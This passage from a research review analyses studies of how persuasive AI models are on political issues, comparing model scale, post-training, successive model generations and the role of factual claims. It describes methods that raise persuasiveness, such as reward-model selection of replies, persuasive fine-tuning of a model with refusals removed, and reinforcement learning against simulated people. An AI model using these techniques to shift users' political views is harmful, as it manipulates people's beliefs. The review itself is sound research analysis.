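| Stays fixed | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.3) | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Grows in proportion to parameters | 1.45 (0.75 to 2.15) | 1.6 to 1.8 |

These conversions are rough calculations from the published slopes, and neither paper reports them. Scale matters less in conversation than in single messages under the first assumption and slightly more under the second, but that increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the single-message slope. The models in the Levers study fall between the two assumptions. The Qwen models were all trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion tokens of text despite a 144-fold range in parameters, while the Llama models were trained on about 15 trillion.

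Plotting the conversation results against parameters avoids the conversion. An unweighted line through the seven chat-tuned Qwen models has a slope of 1.26 points per unit of ln N, the same as the single-message slope. Adding the three Llama models lowers the slope to 1.22. This calculation is also rough and uses only the first experiment, but it gives no sign that scale matters more in conversation.

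Parameters may also be the more informative measure. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of parameters predicted persuasiveness far better than the amount of training text did. The conversation results are mixed. Llama3-8B had over four times the compute of Qwen1.5-7B, almost entirely because it was trained on more text, but it was no more persuasive. Llama3-70B had about five times the compute of Qwen1.5-72B and was 1.7 points more persuasive.

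Several differences between the studies make any comparison of slopes uncertain:

- **Incoherent small models.** Failed messages by the smallest models can make the single-message slope steeper. That sample went down to 70 million parameters, while the smallest model in the conversation study had 500 million.
- **Guessed sizes.** The single-message slope depends partly on the sizes assumed for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.
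- **Issues.** Each slope depends mainly on ten issues, from the US in one case and the UK in the other. The gain from scale varied considerably between issues in the single-message study. The method for the conversation slope has no term for such variation, so its interval is probably too narrow as a guide to other issues.
- **Instructions and training.** The message writers received a plain request for a persuasive argument, not one of eight strategies, and their generic training used a tenth as many examples.

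In conversation, Qwen1.5-7B was 3.3 points less persuasive than Llama3-405B, which had the same generic training. That gap is no larger than expected, since the line fitted to single-message results predicts 5.1 points between models of those sizes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that scale matters more in conversation, even though in single messages Qwen1.5-7B was, possibly by luck, not significantly less persuasive than the leading commercial models.

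The closest to a direct test is a comparison of the two models that persuaded in both formats. Conversation added 3.60 points for GPT-4.5 and 2.94 for GPT-4o, as we would expect if larger models benefited more from conversation. But the difference is only 0.66 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 2.5, and the two models also had different post-training and argued about different issues. A better experiment would have chat-tuned models of several sizes both write messages and hold conversations about the same issues, with participants randomly assigned to a model and a format.

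## How much persuasiveness does post-training add?

Post-training can add more persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but the gain varies widely between models. In the Levers study, a method that picks the most promising of several replies made open models 2.32 points more persuasive and leading commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3 points, most likely because OpenAI post-trained them differently, but the company did not disclose what it had changed.

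### Three kinds of post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the examples used for the open models' generic chat training. Models with only this training are the baseline for the open-model results below.

Developer post-training usually aims at a helpful and safe assistant, so any effect on persuasion may be a side effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods of persuasion post-training, supervised fine-tuning and a reward model, both separately and together.

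### Imitating conversations and choosing replies

To get examples of successful persuasion for fine-tuning, the researchers took conversations from the first experiment, leaving out the less persuasive models. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the issue, the initial opinion and personal characteristics, then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had ended up furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the model on about 9,000 of these to produce similar replies.

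The reward model is a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It reads the conversation so far and predicts how persuasive the whole conversation will be. After each message from the participant, the model they were talking to generated 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

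Calling this second method "training" is a little loose, because the reward model was trained but the parameters of the model that writes the replies did not change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such methods, calls the procedure best-of-N sampling and describes it as a way to improve replies without further training.

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, so the researchers applied it only to open models. A reward model can work with any model that will produce several replies, but it adds computation to every turn of a conversation.

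### What the two methods added to open models

The second experiment tested two open models from Meta, each in four versions. The table shows each version's effect in points, relative to the control group.

| Model | Generic chat training only | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, across both models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not significantly different from zero. They found no sign that the reward model works better or worse when the talking model has been fine-tuned (interaction of −0.26 points, −1.11 to 0.60).

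The paper's abstract reports that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". The supplement shows that this figure is the effect of the reward model alone on the smaller Llama, whose persuasiveness rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The same method raised the larger Llama's persuasiveness by 28% and that of the commercial models by about 6%. The 51% looks especially large because the smaller Llama started low.

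With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 points in the same experiment and took an estimated fifty times as much compute to train. Llama-3.1-8B was still much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which scored 11.44 points.

*Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, the University of Oxford's press release about the paper, credits the 51% increase to fine-tuning and reward modelling together. In it, Kobi Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. But fine-tuning alone took the small model only to 6.72 points. The model matched GPT-4o only when a specially trained version of GPT-4o chose its replies.

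This weakens the worry that anyone with a laptop could build a highly persuasive system. Repeating the result would require a reward model of similar quality and tens of thousands of conversations, with each person's opinions measured before and after. A much smaller reward model might work just as well, since judging a reply may be easier than writing one, but the experiment did not test this.

However, a better-designed system could gain more than 2.32 points. All the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same instruction, such as to tell stories or cite facts, so the reward model could not switch to a better strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their result a likely lower bound.

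### Why imitation helped so little

One likely reason is that a conversation's success depends mostly on the person being persuaded. Some people change their minds easily and some answer carelessly, and either can make a conversation look very persuasive.

As a rough calculation, suppose differences between people that the researchers can't predict have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, as in the first section's example, and real differences in how persuasive the conversations are have a standard deviation of 3 points. The top quarter of conversations would then end about 16 points above the prediction on average, but only 3² / (3² + 12.5²), or about 5%, of that excess would come from better persuasion. A model that learned to imitate those conversations perfectly would gain about 0.9 points.

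The reward model was trained on the same noisy outcomes, but its training data also included the failures. It could learn what distinguishes more persuasive replies from less persuasive ones, and the researchers could use its predictions to select one of twelve candidate replies.

### Why the commercial models gained less

The reward model had no detectable effect on the commercial models' persuasiveness in the second experiment (−0.08 points, interval −1.05 to 0.88) and added 0.80 points in the third (0.33 to 1.26). The precision-weighted average of the two results is 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8.

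| Model | Experiment | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

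Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models produce more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Some simple mathematics shows why this would matter. If the persuasiveness of candidate replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 20 is 1.87 standard deviations better. A real reward model makes mistakes, so the expected gain is

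gain = r × s × e

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness in points, r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and actual persuasiveness, and e is 1.63 or 1.87.

Suppose r is 0.5. If the candidates vary a lot, with s = 3, choosing among 12 adds about 2.4 points, close to the result for the open models. If they vary little, with s = 0.8, choosing among 20 adds only about 0.75 points, close to the result for the commercial models in the third experiment. These values of r and s are invented, and the formula treats a whole conversation as a single choice, although the reward model chose a reply at every turn. Still, the calculation shows that a difference in variety alone could explain the gap between the open and commercial models.

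Producing more candidates would not help much. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so going from 20 candidates to 100 would raise a gain of 0.75 points to only about 1. A larger pool could even make the result worse, since it is more likely to contain replies that score highly only because of the reward model's errors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

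Two other explanations fit the results less well. One is that the commercial models may have been close to the limit of how far people can be persuaded. The most persuasive models should then have gained least, but in the third experiment GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained most. The other is that the reward model may have been bad at judging models it had not seen in training. But its training data included many conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gained almost nothing. These results don't rule out either explanation, because the margin of error on each GPT model's gain in the third experiment is roughly ±0.9 points.

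A good instruction increased these models' persuasiveness more than the reward model did. In the Levers study, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points on average, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave this kind of instruction to newer commercial models, and it was enough for them to beat elite debaters.

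### How much does developer post-training matter?

The Levers study compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, and found the newer one 3.50 points more persuasive (95% interval 2.91 to 4.09). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training. The gap is larger than the gain they would expect from ten times the compute of current leading models (1.59 points) or even a hundred times (3.19 points).

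The comparison with a hundredfold increase depends on which conversations are included. The 3.50-point gap between the two models comes from all their conversations, about half of which used the reward model, while the line for scale uses only models without it. Without the reward model, the gap is 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99), almost exactly what the line predicts for a hundredfold increase.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the newer version was more persuasive, but it doesn't show why. The study lists the same compute for both versions because it uses a single outside estimate for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have continued pre-training on newer text or released a different underlying model under the same name. It could also have trained the newer version to imitate a larger model, which would count as post-training even though some of the benefit would come from the larger model's scale.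 Post-training is still the most plausible main cause, since companies often revise it between versions and repeating pre-training is expensive.

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B in the first experiment give cleaner evidence because they share the same pre-trained model. One received the researchers' generic chat training and the other Alibaba's own post-training. Alibaba's version moved opinion 8.68 points and the generic version 6.26, a difference of 2.4 points with a margin of error of at most 1.6. So a developer's post-training can make a model substantially more persuasive than a simple generic recipe does.

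A developer's own post-training doesn't always make a model more persuasive than generic chat training does. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as Llama-3.1-405B with generic chat training, and the two had nearly the same estimated compute. GPT-4o scored 8.43 points to Llama's 8.70 in the first experiment, and 8.45 to 8.10 in the second. Differences in pre-training could be hiding a benefit from OpenAI's post-training, but the scores show no advantage like that of Alibaba's version.

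Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains at the frontier are more likely to come from new post-training methods than from scale. The GPT-4o result makes this plausible, but it is the largest gap they found, and they compare it with an average gain from scale. Their own reward model added an average of 0.63 points on commercial models, less than half the gain the line predicts for a tenfold increase in compute. The evidence that post-training can outweigh scale is stronger than the evidence that it usually will.

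### Converting the gains into compute

One way to compare post-training with scale is to ask how much more pre-training compute would produce the same gain. If each tenfold increase adds b points, the answer is

equivalent increase in compute = 10^(gain / b)

The reward model increased persuasiveness by 2.32 points on open models. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to using about 18 times (10^1.27) as much compute. The following figures are this report's calculations, not results from the Levers study. The last column shows how the compute equivalent changes across the 95% interval for the slope.

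| Source of the gain | Points | Slope used | Equivalent compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.83 | 18 times | 11 to 43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.5 times | 2 to 4 |
| GPT-4o versions, all conversations | 3.50 | 1.59 | 160 times | 44 to 1,900 |
| GPT-4o versions, no reward model | 3.15 | 1.59 | 96 times | 30 to 880 |

The ranges are wide because the slope is in the exponent, so small errors in it change the result greatly. They would be wider still if they included the uncertainty in the gains. The choice of slope matters even more. Among models with developer post-training, the estimated slope was only 0.32 points, and using it for GPT-4o would give a compute increase of more than ten billion times. That slope could also be zero, in which case no amount of compute would match the gain.

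The GPT-4o conversions also extrapolate the trend far beyond the scale of any model in the study. Some evidence suggests that persuasiveness levels off with scale, in which case even a thousandfold increase might not add 3.5 points.

A direct comparison avoids these problems for the open models. Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model was 1.3 points more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B without it, though it was pre-trained with about a fiftieth of the compute. The margin of error is at most 1.1 points, so the smaller model was probably more persuasive.

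Neither comparison includes the resources needed for the reward model. The researchers had to collect the conversations, train a version of GPT-4o on them, and then generate and score at least 12 replies for each one they sent. The method saves pre-training compute but requires extra data collection and more compute in every later conversation.

### Training that changes the persuader itself

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a clearer benefit from fine-tuning. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone had modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

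1. fine-tuning on text from conspiracy websites, which also overcame its remaining refusals
2. fine-tuning on persuasive arguments from a public dataset
3. preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favor the more persuasive one

In October 2026, researchers reported results from 835 US adults, whom they had randomly assigned to five groups. One group read a plain statement of each position. The other four read texts that the researchers had tailored to each reader. GPT-4 wrote the texts for one of these groups, and another model wrote them for the other three, after one, two or three stages of training. Everyone gave their opinion on ten issues before and after reading.

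| Text | People | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Plus persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| Plus preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference optimization added only 0.03, and GPT-4 did no better than the plain statement. The changes are in units of the study's own opinion scale, so they aren't comparable with the points used elsewhere in this report. The 0.30 also isn't comparable with standardized effects from most other studies, because it is standardized by the spread of people's average change over ten issues rather than the spread of their opinions on one issue.

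This result may differ from that of the Levers study, where fine-tuning barely helped, because the two studies had different baselines. The Levers baseline was a model with ordinary chat training, which could already argue competently. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one that had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may come from relearning how to write a proper argument. No group read texts by the original Llama, so the experiment can't show whether persuasive fine-tuning improved on ordinary training.

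The study's failure to find a benefit from preference optimization is also weak evidence that the method doesn't increase persuasiveness. With about 175 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, which left the model little new to learn.

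The GPT-4 result is a reason for caution about the whole experiment. In the Levers study, a single message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points, so it would be surprising if GPT-4 had no effect at all. In a follow-up analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 was also well ahead of the plain statement at low, medium and high initial opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages for the two. They did not register their plans in advance, and the data violated several assumptions of their main statistical test.

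Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the more successful ones more likely. This requires far more conversations than most researchers could hold with real people, so they simulate the audience. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to persuade a larger model playing people who resisted for different reasons, such as feeling pressured or seeing the proposal as a threat to their identity.

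A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions after each turn, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal, and rewarded the model for any improvement. In 120 new scenarios with the resulting model, the simulated person fully accepted the proposal 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without these extra rewards. The best of five models that had no such training, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%.

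This is a large improvement, but the trained model may not have become better at changing minds. Outright rejections were rare for every model, at 4% to 11%. The models differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision, so the trained model may have improved more at getting hesitant listeners to commit than at winning over opponents. The simulated people also followed rules written by the researchers. One rule made them permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader had used more than twice without progress. A model can do well by learning such rules even if real people don't behave that way.

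Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's skill carried over to simulated people played by other models, which makes it less likely that it had only learned the quirks of one model. But models can share mistakes about people, as Chen, Chen and Li found when they had eight models judge which Reddit replies had changed someone's mind. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), which takes a similar approach to training, warns that simulated users can be biased, drift out of character and react strongly to small changes in their instructions. Measuring how many points this kind of training adds would require a randomized experiment with people.

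## Are newer frontier models more persuasive than older ones?

Some newer models are clearly more persuasive than their predecessors when researchers test both in the same way, but others show no detectable gain. The overall rise is much smaller than the headline results of successive studies suggest, because researchers have kept changing the test along with the models.

### The first reports

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., Anthropic, April 2024) reported that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Participants rated their support for a claim, such as that colleges should not pay student athletes, then read an argument written by a model or a person and rated their support again.

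Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, praise this design for measuring real changes of opinion, unlike tests that ask people how persuasive a text seems. But they note that people who read the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part before, and that Durmus and colleagues compared average results across all claims instead of comparing arguments about the same claim. For example, if opinions on athletes' pay are easy to change, a writer whose arguments on that topic have more readers will look more persuasive than an equally good writer. All the models came from one company and wrote single messages, so the trend might not hold for other companies' models or for conversation.

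*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results comparing models with people, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than the humans (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that is a lead of half a point (interval about −1.2 to 2.3). The results varied a lot, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling noise.

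The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half the participants come from the two experiments in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues.

Hölbling and colleagues looked for a trend by adding the studies in chronological order and recalculating the average each time. The early results leaned toward the human writers, and the average then moved to about zero. The researchers caution that the shift may reflect a change in how people used the models, because later studies more often used conversation.

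When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for differences in format and subject, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appeared significantly more persuasive than the newer GPT-4 models, by 0.22 standard deviations. This comparison depends on just two studies, because single messages about health are the only combination of format and subject that includes both groups. In the GPT-3 study, participants rated how effective messages about vaccination seemed, while in the GPT-4 study, they gave their own policy views or intentions after reading a story. The result should therefore not be taken as evidence that persuasiveness fell. Hölbling and colleagues also warn that their adjusted model has too many variables for 12 results.

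### From no advantage to a clear one

The strongest apparent evidence that newer models are more persuasive comes from one research group at Yale, which tested chatbots against videos by human advocates in 2024 and 2025. The older Claude models were no more persuasive than the videos, but newer models from four companies clearly were.

| Date | Model | Instructions | Chatbot's words (median) | Human comparison | Chatbot's lead |
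|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Listen, build rapport, use simple language | 258 | 3-minute video | None |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar | 281 | Campaign ads of 30–60 seconds | None |
| August 2025 | Four newer models | Persuade, with or without a request for facts | 614 | 43-second video; earlier result for an ad | 7–8 percentage points |

The first two rows come from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. In the December experiment, with 5,198 people, the chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fee that public colleges charge residents. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a video of a teacher. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the ads did slightly better than the chatbot on that scale, but both won over the same share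 of people.

The last row shows the first experiment of the Yale benchmark, in which Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues. On immigration, the chatbots argued for in-state tuition and raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the human video. On the minimum wage, they argued against an increase to $15 an hour and raised the share of opponents by 13.6 points.

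The minimum-wage comparison is weaker than the immigration one. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers instead used the result for an ad in their 2025 study. That ad had an effect of 9.7 points, which they adjusted to 5.9 for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted figure has half the standard error of the unadjusted one, which is surprising because this kind of adjustment usually makes an estimate less precise. Using the unadjusted figure shrinks the chatbots' lead from 7.7 points to 3.9, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7.3.

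The immigration results allow a rough comparison over time. In both years, the human video raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 points, although the videos were different. The chatbot's effect rose from about 13 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22.4 with Claude Sonnet 4. This gain may not be due to the model alone, because the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, and the researchers had dropped the earlier instructions about listening, rapport and simple language.

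The request for facts does not explain the gain, since chatbots without it did at least as well on immigration (21.0 points). But those chatbots also didn't have the earlier instructions, which may have made the older models less persuasive. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer instructions would show how much of the gain came from the model.

### Which models ranked highest?

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people, keeping xAI's Grok 4 and replacing the other three models with newer ones. This time the chatbot always opposed the participant's initial view, so there were four combinations of issue and side. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side.

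| Model | For in-state tuition | Against in-state tuition | For $15 wage | Against $15 wage | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

The pooled estimates have wide intervals, such as 8.7 to 28.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the effects differ so much between the four combinations. Every model was tested on the same four combinations, so comparing models within each column is more informative. Claude leads Grok by 12.3 points in the first column and 6.0 in the last, and chance would not easily explain either gap.

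The evidence that Grok was the least persuasive model is stronger than the evidence that Claude was the most persuasive. Grok was last in all four columns, and this was also true on the full five-point scale. Claude was first in three of the four columns but in only two on the five-point scale, where its pooled effect was 0.58 points and GPT-5's was 0.56. The ranking also depends on the instructions, since asking for facts made Claude more persuasive and GPT-5 less persuasive.

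The order had been similar in August. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both issues, and Grok 4 came last on immigration. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was last on the five-point scale but slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 in the share of people it won over.

### Did the newer models gain ground on Grok 4?

Comparing the August and November results directly would be misleading, because only the November experiment restricted each chatbot to people who disagreed with it. But Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a common reference. If the other companies' models became more persuasive, their lead over Grok 4 should have grown.

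The table compares the leads for the two positions that chatbots argued in both experiments, in percentage points.

| Company | For in-state tuition, August | November | Against $15 wage, August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 3.6 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 2.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 0.2 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

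All six leads grew, by 4.2 points on average. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of at most about 3.7 points. All six increases depend on the same results for Grok 4, so they are not independent evidence. If Grok 4 had scored low by chance in November, every lead would have been inflated.

The difference in audience could also have widened the gaps between models, since an audience of opponents contains more people who can switch sides. If that were the main reason, Grok 4's effect should have grown too. From August to November, it hardly changed on tuition (from 18.8 to 19.1 points) and fell on the minimum wage (from 12.7 to 10.2).

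On the five-point scale, the average lead grew by only 0.09 points, with a margin of error of up to 0.10. The newer models may therefore have improved mainly at moving people across the line between opposition and support. Google's gain also partly reflects a change of product line, because its Flash models are smaller and cheaper. Overall, this is moderate evidence that the newer models were more persuasive.

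### Did general ability cause the rise?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in models' general ability drive a substantial increase in political persuasiveness. Their experiments randomly assigned people to models but could not vary a model's general ability while keeping everything else the same, so they don't establish that general ability caused the increase.

Grok 4 is a counterexample from their own data. They cite its score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning, to show how fast models were improving. That was about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Similarly, two OpenAI models were more persuasive than Grok-3 in the Levers study, even though Grok-3 had greater estimated compute.

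General ability could still matter within each company's models. xAI may train its models to write in a less persuasive style, in which case a more able Grok would be more persuasive than a less able Grok but still less persuasive than Claude. The growing leads over Grok 4 fit this explanation, since each of the other companies had released a more able model. They fit equally well with a change in post-training that made models more persuasive but not more able. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test several generations of each company's models at the same time and check whether persuasiveness rises with scores on general tests.

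### Models against expert persuaders

Campaign videos are a weak standard for a chatbot because a video cannot answer objections. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead paired people with either a model or a human persuader for a live text conversation. The first version of the paper, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, covers four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

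The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The researchers told every model to persuade with information. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had increasing amounts of skill and preparation:

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
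|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Two more 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

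The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. All the groups except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000.

After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for coaching. They could practice against the model, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

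No human persuader in the first two experiments matched the models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect, and the largest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. The models also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. People were more likely to drop out of conversations with humans in these experiments, but the models still led when the researchers allowed for the worst plausible effect of the dropout.

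The estimate of the models' effect depends on the analysis. It is 13.9 points in the analysis of the first two experiments, but about 12.9 if you take the table's effect for laypeople, canvassers or uncoached debaters and add the models' lead over that group. The lead over uncoached debaters is 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another. The models lead in both, but a one-point difference between this study and another could come from the choice of analysis alone.

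These results show that leading models were more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversation, but the lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. The results don't show when models overtook people. Earlier studies mostly used weaker models, shorter exchanges and different human opponents, so the change from the meta-analysis's average of about zero to a lead over world champions doesn't measure progress.

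### Older and newer models side by side

The expert-persuader study included both older models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 2026 models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20). Clark (2026) ranks the two Claude models above the other four in the newsletter *Import AI 462*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer.

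On this ranking, Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, was more persuasive than GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both from 2026. Which company made a model seems to matter at least as much as when it was released. The Yale benchmark supports this, with Claude usually first and Grok usually last, although the two studies differ in country, issues and instructions. A ranking alone does not show how large the gaps between models are.

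The study also allows a rough comparison between the two generations. The dates suggest that the first two experiments used the three older models and the third used the three newer ones. All three experiments used the same issues, type of control group and strategy in the instructions. In a later version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report no meaningful differences between the experiments' results, so the newer models do not seem to have been much more persuasive as a group.

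That comparison could still hide some progress. The older group included a Gemini model and the newer group a Grok model, and Grok did worse than Gemini in the Yale benchmark. If Grok 4.20 was also weak, it would have lowered the newer group's average and hidden gains by Claude or GPT. Some participants also took part in more than one experiment, and they may have reacted differently after already arguing with a persuasive chatbot.

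### A time trend or a change of test?

The average persuasive effect rose from 5.8 points in the single-message study in spring 2024 to 9.4 in the Levers study a year later and 13.9 in the expert-persuader study. But Hackenburg and colleagues changed more than the models between these studies. They moved from single messages to conversations, stopped including small models, and replaced a mixture of eight instructions with the one that had worked best. In the last study, they also let the debaters choose issues on which they expected to be persuasive.

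Such changes could explain the rise from 9.4 to 13.9 points without any improvement in the best models after March 2025. In the Levers study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o without a reward model moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points across all eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. If GPT-4o gained that much over its own average, it would have reached about 14 points, as high as the average for the models in the expert-persuader study. This calculation is crude, and the two studies used different issues.

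Comparisons within a single experiment are a better guide. In the Levers study, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, was almost as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were both considerably more persuasive than the August version. The measured persuasiveness of OpenAI's models therefore barely rose in nearly two years, then rose by about 3 points within months.

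The Yale benchmark suggests another gain between the August and November 2025 models, but the expert-persuader study shows no clear gain from late 2025 to spring 2026. Persuasiveness has improved with particular releases, but these few comparisons do not support a steady yearly rate.

To measure the trend reliably, researchers would need to include the same older model in every new study. Companies update and withdraw commercial models, so an open model such as Llama-3.1-405B would work better. Anyone can keep an exact copy of it, and the Levers study has already measured its effect in two experiments. If its effect rose from one study to the next, the cause would have to be the test or the participants, and researchers could subtract that rise from the apparent progress of the newer models.

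## Why do models that state more facts persuade more?

Conversations that contain more factual claims tend to be more persuasive, and a model loses much of its advantage over expert humans when it can write only as much as they do. But the number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Two recent GPT models became less persuasive when asked to give more facts, and coached debaters were as persuasive as a model that made more than twice as many claims.

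### How researchers counted and checked claims

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out every claim that a fact-checker could test, such as "this would create 40,000 jobs" but not "we owe this to our children." GPT-4o found 466,769 of these claims in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. A conversation's information density is the number of these claims it contains. The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate.

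Two professional fact-checkers did the same work for 198 messages. GPT-4o's results correlated with the average of theirs at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers agreed less with each other (0.78 and 0.67), so these ratings, especially for accuracy, involve some judgment. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show how well the method works for models that write differently or make many more claims.

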